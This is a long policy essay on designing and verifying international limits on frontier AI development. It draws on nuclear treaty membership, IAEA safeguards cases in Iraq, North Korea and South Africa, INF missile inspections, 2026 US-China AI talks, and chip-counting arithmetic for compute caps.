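Suppose a restraint agreement is meant to last T years and party i would need tᵢ years to take the forbidden step. Any party whose tᵢ is less than T could spoil the agreement. The designer can persuade that party to join, or get its suppliers to cut it off so that tᵢ rises above T. The smallest sufficient group is therefore the capable parties that nobody can cut off, plus the suppliers that can cut off the other capable parties.

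The number of parties able to break a compute cap depends heavily on where the cap is set. An H100 chip running at 40% of its maximum speed completes about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP a year. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take about 8,000 of these chips a year, and the chips would cost roughly $250 million at 2025 prices. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 80 chips, costing roughly $2.5 million. Only large companies and governments could easily spend $250 million, but many universities and medium-sized firms could spend $2.5 million. A low cap therefore has too many potential violators to sign up one by one, and has to rely on chip suppliers.

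### Who had to join three nuclear agreements

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to open their territory and stop their own bomb project while the Americans still had an arsenal.

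Boudreaux and colleagues blame the Soviet Union's rejection of the plan on fear of a permanent American lead. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study Hatz also covers, also blame the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. A fairer order of steps might therefore not have saved the plan. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, only three years later, so an agreement without it had little chance of lasting.

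The NPT avoided that dispute by letting the countries that already had bombs keep them. It took effect in 1970, after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other countries had ratified it. France and China stayed out until 1992. The treaty could start without them because it would not have required them to disarm. But its ban on helping other countries get the bomb did not bind them until they joined, and in the early 1980s China gave Pakistan a bomb design.

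Many of the other members resent this arrangement. India first exploded a device in 1974, after the treaty's 1967 cutoff for nuclear powers, so it could join only by disarming. Indian officials have called the system "nuclear apartheid". In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty that would ban nuclear weapons for everyone, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Nearly all the NPT's members have stayed despite their complaints, which suggests that most still consider it better than nothing. But resentment has made the rules harder to tighten. Brazil has refused the stricter inspections that the IAEA introduced in 1997, partly because the nuclear powers have not disarmed. This problem could be worse for a compute cap, which the parties would have to keep lowering.

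The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it is still not in force because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. These countries took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors. Some governments insisted on the list because they did not want to be bound while India, Pakistan or Israel remained free to test. India objected to being named and refused to sign. Pakistan and North Korea have not signed either. The United States, China, Israel, Iran and Egypt signed but have not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

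The more countries such a rule names, the less likely it is that all of them will ratify. If each country has a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all ratify is about 86% for three countries but only 10% for 44. Real decisions are not independent, and the chance may be even lower when rivals wait for each other.

The treaty still seems to have had some effect. For at least 25 years after 1996, none of the five recognized nuclear powers conducted a nuclear test explosion. The treaty's members have also built a worldwide monitoring network, but they cannot demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force.

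The 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone had a better rule. It also required every country in the region to ratify, but any country could waive that condition and be bound immediately. Most did, and the last holdout, Cuba, ratified in 2002. An AI agreement could similarly take effect once the United States and China had ratified it, and allow either to suspend its obligations if a named outsider did what the agreement prohibits. The outsider could not then block the agreement just by refusing to sign.

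### The nuclear suppliers' club

India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven countries that sold nuclear technology began meeting in London to agree on what they would export and under what conditions. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. It has no treaty, and each government applies the shared guidelines through its own export laws.

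Two of the founders would have been awkward treaty partners, because France had not joined the NPT and the Soviet Union was the United States' main enemy. Both still had reason to stop competitors from winning sales by placing fewer conditions on buyers. The club therefore started with countries that could make the goods, whatever their views on the wider nuclear order.

The suppliers' club can delay a determined buyer, but its strictness depends on what its most influential members want. A network led by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, with some parts made in countries outside the club. Members have also made exceptions for friendly countries. In 2008, under American pressure, they exempted India from the rule against nuclear trade with countries that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities.

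### The United States, China and the makers of chips

For frontier AI, the United States and China are the essential participants because they lead in models and computing capacity, and neither can be cut off for long. In an essay about countries that might stay outside the MIRI draft, the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds Taiwan and the Netherlands because they control crucial parts of the chip supply chain.

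Few companies make up that chain. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, in only a couple of plants. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits using extreme ultraviolet light. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. The MIRI team thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies cooperated, an outside country would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI chips. Its existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

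This seems a stronger position than the nuclear suppliers ever had, since many countries can mine uranium or machine centrifuge parts. But it depends on China, the target of the current chip controls. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees "a paucity of orders" from China for the best Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy, while Chinese firms try to build their own supply chain. Bessent thinks those firms are probably many years behind. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators widely believe that further restrictions will only speed up self-sufficiency. If they are right, controls imposed without China could eventually create a second group of suppliers with no reason to refuse customers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group avoided this by including the Soviet Union from the start.

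Taiwan also poses a legal difficulty, because Beijing considers it part of China and would not accept it as a party to a treaty between states. The IAEA handles the same problem by inspecting Taiwan's nuclear facilities under arrangements that involve the United States, without recognizing Taiwan as a state. A chip agreement could bind TSMC in a similar way, or through export rules that already apply to American technology in its plants.

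Countries without chips still matter, though less. The MIRI team worries that parties could secretly move forbidden research to countries outside the agreement, and that researchers could emigrate to them. The number of people able to advance frontier AI is fairly small, so even a few could greatly help an outside project. Members would also have to spend money monitoring each country outside the agreement. The team therefore wants eventual membership to be at least as broad as the NPT's, with penalties for staying out and incentives to join, such as access to the members' computing clusters.

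### How much time a lead buys

If the leading parties stop, others may catch up. An outsider that is λ months behind and advances at r times the leaders' former pace reaches their level after λ/r months. The table gives this time for several cases.

| Outsider's lag when the leaders stop | At the leaders' old pace | At half that pace | At a quarter of that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
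| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Outsiders' progress might slow because they often learn from the leaders' published methods and train on the output of the leaders' models. A shortage of chips would slow them further. But even at a quarter of the old pace, an outsider six months behind would catch up in two years. An agreement meant to last decades, like the MIRI draft, therefore has to include every serious developer or deny chips to those it leaves out.

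A short waiting period may need fewer parties. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, a 60-day wait before using each new model for research delayed superintelligence by about four months. An outsider that started six months behind and kept to the leaders' pace from before the wait would reach superintelligence two months after them. The leading companies could therefore accept the rule alone without being overtaken, although their government might dislike losing two-thirds of its lead. If the lead were only three months, the outsider would overtake them.

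The length of the lead also determines how long one country can wait for another to join. The MIRI team thinks it would not be enough for the leading country to halt alone, because the country in second place would catch up and continue. Lifland's proposal that the United States pause first therefore makes most sense as a way to open negotiations with a deadline. The deadline is hard to set because nobody knows exactly how far behind a rival's unreleased models are.

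An agreement needs to include the government of every developer that might release the weights of a model above the line, even if that developer will never lead the field. Anyone with enough chips can train a released model further, so a single release can add thousands of capable parties. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and are some months behind the strongest closed ones. China's membership would cover many of these developers, provided its government was willing to restrict open releases, which have helped Chinese companies find users abroad.

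### The dispute over a two-tier regime

The main argument for an agreement led by a few countries is speed. Two governments can settle terms faster than 190, and most of the 190 have no frontier developer to restrain. If the danger is close, waiting for everyone could mean having no agreement when it is needed. The few countries that control the chips could also enforce the rules on others without first getting their consent.

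Hatz notes that clubs of technologically advanced states could deepen global inequality, a longstanding criticism of the nuclear regime. Countries outside an AI club would live under limits they had not negotiated, while its members kept the most powerful systems and decided when anyone could build better ones.

Similar suspicions shape some Chinese writing about a pause. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* warned that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years and called for a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The pause would take effect only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together under effective verification. In Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Yao Xu and four colleagues infer that both the United States and China would have to take part, and doubt that either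 would.

Some of the Fudan team's doubts concern Anthropic's motives. The company filed confidentially for a stock market listing, at a valuation of $965 billion, three days before the proposal and released new frontier models five days after it. The team also cites analysts who think a pause would make it harder for new firms to enter the market and so extend Anthropic's advantage. The team finds the proposal still less persuasive because of the company's ties to American intelligence agencies and the military. It also thinks two restrictions that Anthropic places on military use, against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, mostly protect people in the United States.

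A pause might still not be bad for China. A company can profit from a proposal that also reduces a shared danger, and a country that is behind loses less by stopping than one that is ahead, unless it expected to overtake the leader. But the suspicion affects what a Chinese negotiator could accept. An American offer that came with tighter chip controls would look much like the Baruch Plan, since China would give up its chance to catch up while the United States kept its advantage.

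The Fudan team makes a different objection, that no pause could cover all of the thousands of startups, academic laboratories and open-source groups working on AI. This is unconvincing if the compute limit is high, because very few of those groups can afford a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. It becomes more convincing as training methods improve and the limit has to fall.

Designers can respond in several ways to the objection that an agreement would lock in the leaders' advantage. The simplest is to make the leaders stop too, which the NPT never did. But a rule that applies to everyone can still favor the leaders. The MIRI draft would ban all new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but American and Chinese companies could keep using the much larger models they have already trained, while everyone else would be forbidden to build an equivalent. Setting the limit at the current frontier would let others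 catch up, but it would also bring more parties close to the danger.

Another answer is to define the classes by something a country can change. India could do nothing about the NPT's cutoff date, but an AI agreement could let any country conduct larger training runs if its facilities and security met a published standard. A time limit would also help, as long as the restricted countries could still refuse an extension. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. By extending it indefinitely in 1995, the non-nuclear members gave up their best opportunity to demand disarmament.

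Another option is to share the gains. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals Hatz reviews, combines domestic regulation of frontier AI with broad sharing of its benefits and joint restrictions on supplies to countries that don't take part. Restricted countries might reasonably ask for a vote as well, because a new government can drop a promise of benefits. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would initially control the Executive Council, so other members would have little say over the limits that bind them.

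A small first group seems justified if the danger is near, since an agreement that binds the two leading countries removes most of the immediate risk. But its founders should include a way for other countries to become equal members in the original agreement, because the nuclear powers have had little reason to accept one since the Nonproliferation Treaty was signed.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

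Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, whose countries make up the proposed core, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua University's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* An earlier meeting in Geneva in May 2024 had gone badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch: the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

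The September agreement, reached during Xi's state visit to Washington, is the firmest so far because both governments published nearly the same text. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms each point. The main difference is that the Chinese text still uses "AI", although Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

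Neither text limits what anyone may build. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the measures have no verification or enforcement and do not amount to arms control. She compares them to the Cold War's confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. The alert channel is also incomplete. The White House did not define what counts as an incident, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

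The evidence for an agreement at the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, is weaker. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), lists no such agreement and reports only that Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. Even if both governments accept Bessent's version, it restricts only one use of AI, not its development.

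It is also unclear whether these talks could grow into a wider agreement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trade negotiators have been coordinating much of the AI agenda, and Fudan University researchers expect this to shift the agenda toward export controls and other commercial questions. That could make a bargain easier, since the same officials can offer chips or tariff cuts in return for restraint, but it could also lead either government to give up a safety measure for a better trade deal.

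Both governments would need more technical capacity before they could negotiate a limit on development. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorize action, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Agreeing on a definition of an incident and naming officials responsible for reporting one would be modest progress that outsiders could check.

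## What nuclear inspectors learned about verification

A limit on AI development would need inspectors, which the 2026 understandings between Washington and Beijing do not provide. The IAEA has spent decades checking whether governments are holding back from something they could do. It has sometimes failed, as in Iraq, which ran a large secret nuclear weapons program while IAEA inspectors were visiting its main research center twice a year.

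### How safeguards work

A government that accepts full safeguards begins by declaring all the nuclear material in the country in an initial report. It also sends the agency the design of each nuclear facility, so that inspectors know where material enters, where it leaves and where someone could divert it.

Each facility then keeps accounts of its material, much as a bank does of its money. At regular intervals the operator measures everything on hand and compares the result with the books. The difference is the *material unaccounted for*:

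(opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

In a plant that handles liquids and powders, the amount of nuclear material inspectors measure rarely matches the amount in the plant's records, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors have to judge whether the gap is too large for these causes to explain. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel, and the standard error of its yearly material balance is 1%, or 80 kg. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing a theft and only a 5% chance of a false alarm, the theft has to be about 3.3 standard errors, or 260 kg, which is enough for dozens of bombs.

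Because accounting alone isn't enough, inspectors also seal containers and doors so that nobody can open them without leaving a trace, and they leave cameras running between visits. If a seal is intact, they can usually assume the contents haven't changed. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, but it shows inspectors what to measure again.

During a visit, inspectors compare a plant's records with the government's reports, count items, measure the radiation from some of them and send small samples to a laboratory. Each year the agency draws a conclusion about each country, but the conclusion covers only what the agency had the right to check. India, Israel and Pakistan, for example, place only some of their facilities under safeguards. The agency concluded only that the safeguarded items there had stayed in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened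 across 190 states in 2024*.

### Why the goals include time as well as mass

The agency plans its inspections around a *significant quantity*. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* quotes the official definition, an approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) pairs these amounts with goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion:

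| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The time goals roughly follow how long a government would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Plutonium metal takes about a week, used fuel takes one to three months, and low-enriched uranium may take up to a year because it needs further enrichment. If inspectors discovered eleven months late that 8 kg of plutonium was missing, a bomb could already exist, however accurate their measurement. Inspectors can check low-enriched uranium less often because other governments would have more time to react.

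Some critics consider the amounts too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, to cut them about eightfold for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which would lower the plutonium figure to about 1 kg. The critics seem right about how little material a skilled designer needs, but accounting at a large plant cannot reliably detect even the loss of 8 kg. A lower figure would mostly make inspectors rely more on seals, cameras and frequent visits.

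### Iraq's correct but incomplete declaration

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) describes the twice-yearly inspections at the Tuwaitha research center. They covered two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site. The former inspector Jacques Baute says the visits took place in April and November, in an interview published by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory as *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*. Iraq could use the uninspected buildings all year and the inspected ones between visits.

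After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear program and let inspectors go anywhere. Iraq at first denied having any material usable in weapons. The first inspectors found wrecked buildings stripped of equipment, but noticed that a supposed transformer factory at Tarmiya had a huge electricity supply. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied photographs of the buildings and helped reveal a program to enrich uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned decades before.

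Aerial photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which turned out to be the magnets. When guards at a military camp refused to admit the inspectors, two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by another exit. Colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment. On July 7, 1991, Iraq admitted to working on three enrichment methods. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

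Baute thinks governments were as much to blame as the agency for the failure before 1991, because they had designed safeguards assuming that countries that signed the NPT would keep their word. More curiosity would have helped somewhat, because Iraq had shopped abroad for parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and had left traces in public sources. But it had developed the magnet program almost entirely at home, and hardly anyone outside Iraq knew about it.

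The main reform was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement to a country's safeguards agreement. Governments that accept it declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. The IAEA counted 136 states with a protocol in force by about 2021. In these countries, the agency can try to determine whether all nuclear material is in peaceful use, not just the declared material.

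The protocol still doesn't allow inspection anywhere at any time. Baute calls the powers inspectors had in postwar Iraq "dream conditions" and doubts that any country would grant them unless forced to. More sensitive methods also bring new errors. Kelley (2023), who worked on the inspections in Iraq, reports in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that contamination at the IAEA produced several false positives, which led to wrongful accusations against Iraq.

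### North Korea's mismatched samples

North Korea (the DPRK) joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, nearly five years late. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997) reports that the government then declared less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had extracted all of it from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

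Inspectors took samples of both the plutonium and the radioactive waste left over from separating it. They can date a separation from such samples because one form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate. The analyses pointed to several operations rather than one, and the waste had not come from separating the plutonium that North Korea had shown, so there had to be more of both somewhere. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, compared the waste and the plutonium to mismatched gloves in an April 1993 statement to the Security Council.

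Nuclear waste is much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix noted that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, while producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. The United States gave the agency satellite pictures of two likely waste stores. Inspectors had already visited one of them and seen an ordinary one-story building, but earlier pictures showed a lower floor that the builders had since buried. At the other site, North Koreans had covered the structure with earth and planted trees on it.

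North Korea called both sites military and refused to let inspectors take samples. In February 1993 the agency formally demanded a *special inspection*. Its agreements had always allowed such inspections, but it had never before demanded one at an undeclared site. North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the NPT, but later suspended its withdrawal.

The inspectors had shown that North Korea's declaration was false, but they could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The fuel in the country's reactor could have helped them estimate the amount, because its composition recorded how the reactor had operated. In May 1994 North Korea hastily unloaded the fuel in a way that made the record virtually impossible to reconstruct. A government can therefore keep the amount of undeclared material secret even after inspectors prove its declaration false.

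### Reconstructing South Africa's program

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium that October. It did not say what the uranium was for until March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. It had completed six devices and made parts for a seventh. Officials had destroyed most of the program's classified documents, finishing the day before the announcement.

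The inspectors had to establish that South Africa had not kept a bomb's worth of uranium. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes three checks, one of which compared the uranium-235 that entered the enrichment plant with the amount in everything that came out, including the leftover depleted uranium. Small errors matter a great deal in such a balance. For example, 100 tonnes of natural uranium contains about 711 kg of uranium-235. If a plant leaves 99.5 tonnes of depleted uranium, and the records misstate its enrichment by 0.02 percentage points, about 20 kg of uranium-235 will seem to appear or vanish.

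The first balance showed a discrepancy. Inspectors reviewed technical reports on chemical losses specific to the plant's process and thousands of operating records, including those from periods when the plant was shut down. This reduced the discrepancy to a size that ordinary errors could explain. They also used the records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and found that the declared amount was consistent with the estimate. Finally, they audited every transfer of this uranium to and from the weapons builders.

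A government trying to hide enough material for a bomb would have had to falsify all of these records consistently. The agency still worded its findings cautiously. It wrote that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the balance was consistent, and that it had found no indication of remaining weapons parts.

South Africa's cooperation greatly reduced the inspectors' work. According to Kelley, investigating the weapons took about 30 person-days in the field, and the uranium accounts took hundreds more, compared with about 3,000 person-days in Iraq from 1991 to 1995. South Africa had set only two limits in advance, barring inspectors from investigating its foreign suppliers and its delivery systems. Even so, the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Kelley's main advice to anyone planning a similar inspection is to keep the evidence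 until someone has analyzed it. The IAEA lost many of its South African files in the 1990s and shredded some of them after they turned up in 2008.

### What an inspection gives away

North Korea kept inspectors out because it had something to hide, but honest governments may also refuse. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that access good enough to reassure a rival may also show the rival how to win a war. Let m be the chance that monitoring reveals a violation in a given period. The inspecting side needs m to be at least some minimum, m₁, or cheating would pay. The inspected side can't let m rise above some maximum, m₂, or the inspecting side would learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces. An agreement is possible only if

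m₁ ≤ m₂.

The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating rises when a violator could succeed quickly or gain a great deal. The maximum that a state will accept falls when other secrets are close to what inspectors need to see. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no maximum, and in the model an agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. That result assumes that monitoring can become good enough to catch any violation at once.

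Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in the years between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. Limits on armies or air forces would have required inspectors, and the powers never agreed to any. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

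Iraq, their most striking case, had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that protected him. That service had also hidden the weapons programs, so inspectors had good reason to look there. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

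Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between transparency and security, the 2003 war would not have happened. That conclusion seems too strong. Kelley recounts that Iraq reversed course in 2003 and cooperated extensively, and that inspectors thoroughly documented the absence of a nuclear program, yet the invasion went ahead. Verification can prevent a war only if the other side is willing to accept the findings. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the related point that both sides have to be open to a deal before its enforcement matters.

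### Telling a banned missile from a permitted one

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how negotiators can reduce this conflict. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers, including the Soviet SS-20. The Soviet Union could keep building the longer-range SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. The same factory at Votkinsk had assembled both missiles, and they traveled in sealed canisters of similar size, so the Americans worried that an SS-25 canister might contain an SS-20.

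The United States first proposed inspections of any missile-related facility at any time. Soviet leaders refused, and American officials eventually realized they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own weapons plants either. The negotiators then looked for facts that would distinguish the two missiles and reveal little else.

At the Votkinsk factory, American inspectors used length to tell the banned SS-20 from the SS-25. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed by 20 centimeters. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, up to 30 inspectors lived at Votkinsk and watched the gates around the clock, without ever entering the plant. They could weigh, measure and scan any departing railcar big enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister and look inside.

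If 80 canisters left the plant in a year and one held an SS-20, inspectors who opened eight would have only a 10% chance of finding it. If ten held SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be about 67%. Those odds were good enough because one extra missile would hardly have affected the balance between two huge arsenals. A country's first bomb matters far more, so the IAEA needs a stricter standard.

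At missile bases, inspectors counted warheads without seeing them. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so their neutron patterns differed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that inspectors first measured both types to set a benchmark and later took readings from outside each canister. If a reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50%, the Soviets had to open the canister. Inspectors could also have one canister opened at random, whatever the readings showed.

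The procedures did not end every argument. A former American inspector recalled in The Moscow Times (2015) that the Soviets at Votkinsk once demanded to ship a missile without a scan. They let the Americans inspect it by flashlight instead, and it appeared to be a permitted SS-25. A backup method can settle such a dispute without either side abandoning the treaty.

Measuring a warhead itself is harder, because even a crude reading may reveal its design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed "information barriers", devices that take a secret measurement but display only whether the object passes. Kelley notes that the project ended without anyone using them, partly because of fears that IAEA inspectors from non-nuclear states might still learn design secrets. Such a device has to satisfy both the host, who fears that it will leak secrets, and the inspector, who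 fears that the host has rigged it.

### Four tests for a verification scheme

These cases suggest four tests for any verification scheme, including one for AI:

- **Is the declaration complete as well as correct?** Checking declared sites establishes only correctness. A designer should be able to name the evidence that would lead inspectors to a site nobody had declared, and the rule that would let them in. The IAEA's right to special inspections existed for decades, but Kelley thinks the agency has effectively forfeited it by hardly ever using it. An agreement could prevent this by requiring a certain number of such visits every year, so that a request would not be an accusation.
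- **Do inspectors have sources that the inspected party doesn't control?** If three sources each have a 50% chance of revealing a violation, together they have an 87.5% chance, but only if they fail independently. Three sets of records from the same ministry may be little better than one. A separate source also helps to expose false alarms, such as those from contaminated samples.
- **Does the whole process fit within the breakout time?** Inspectors have to notice a violation, confirm it and persuade other governments, who then need time to act. North Korea submitted its declaration in May 1992, and inspectors had begun raising discrepancies by that summer, but the IAEA did not report the country to the Security Council until April 1993. That would be far too slow for an AI project that needed only months.
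- **Does each measurement reveal no more than the agreement requires?** The length of a missile stage passed this test, and a tour of the factory would have failed it. The difficulty depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that inspectors need more information when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and that this information exposes more secrets when the technology is in use throughout the armed forces and the economy.

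## Verifying limits on AI chips, training and research

A government that wants to check whether a rival is keeping to limits on AI could try to track electricity, data, software or chips. Most proposals focus on chips, because electricity has many other uses, and data and software take up so little space that they are easy to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) bases its verification system on chips for these reasons.

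The approach comes partly from nuclear arms control, which the lead author, Mauricio Baker, studied in a 2023 report. Baker and colleagues take practices from that report, such as escorting inspectors at all times and using cameras to supplement their visits. They also use it to answer the objection that a list of data centers would show an enemy what to target. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger.

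The system has to establish four things, in a framework that Baker and colleagues adapted from one the IAEA uses:

- Declared training and use of AI happened as described.
- That declared work obeyed the rules.
- Known data centers did no large amount of undeclared work.
- There are no large undeclared data centers.

A violator needs to defeat only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. It also covers only projects that run thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand H100s would complete about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, so the system might not detect violations of a cap as low as the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ FLOP.

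### Chips compared with fissile material

Like fissile material, AI chips are hard to make and hard to do without. A handful of companies control their production, and running large numbers of them takes a conspicuous amount of power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts.

Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in one respect, because each is a separate object with a serial number. Each advanced AI chip also contains a unique cryptographic key that can be used to verify its identity. Inspectors can count chips one by one, without having to weigh powders or estimate how much material has stuck to pipes.

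Inspectors can detect the radiation that plutonium gives off, and they can find particles from uranium enrichment by swabbing surfaces long afterward. An AI chip that has spent a month on a forbidden training run, by contrast, looks the same as one that has spent the month answering customers' questions. Chips also have no equivalent of uranium's enrichment level, which can be measured to show how close the material is to weapons grade.

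Tens of millions of chips are in ordinary use at banks, hospitals, universities and software companies, so many inspections would take place in commercial buildings that hold other people's confidential information. This makes the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe especially difficult for AI.

### Counting the chips

New chips are easier to count than existing ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes tracking each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few plants involved. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories for frontier chips will remain infeasible for the next few years.

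Chips already in use are harder to trace. Epoch AI, a research group, identified 20.2 million frontier AI chips from public sources and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that many of these could be traced with more work, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

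An agreement could improve on this by requiring owners to declare their chips and comparing the declarations with sales records. But the official records are a poor starting point. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that American export filings show how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many it has now. The general record-keeping rules don't require an inventory either.

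How accurate the count needs to be depends on the cap. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40% of an H100's maximum. It then completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips for 29 days. Let N be the number of missing chips that one party controls, and T the number of days that inspectors and governments need to find a hidden project and stop it. The cap holds only if

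N × T < 29,000.

With T at 90 days, which would be very fast by nuclear standards, N has to stay below about 320.

An inspector needs an estimate of the world's total to turn this into a share of the world's chips. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's figures for July 2026. More than 60 of the largest AI data centers, finished or under construction, had the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents, but this estimate is very rough because some of the 12 million were not yet running.

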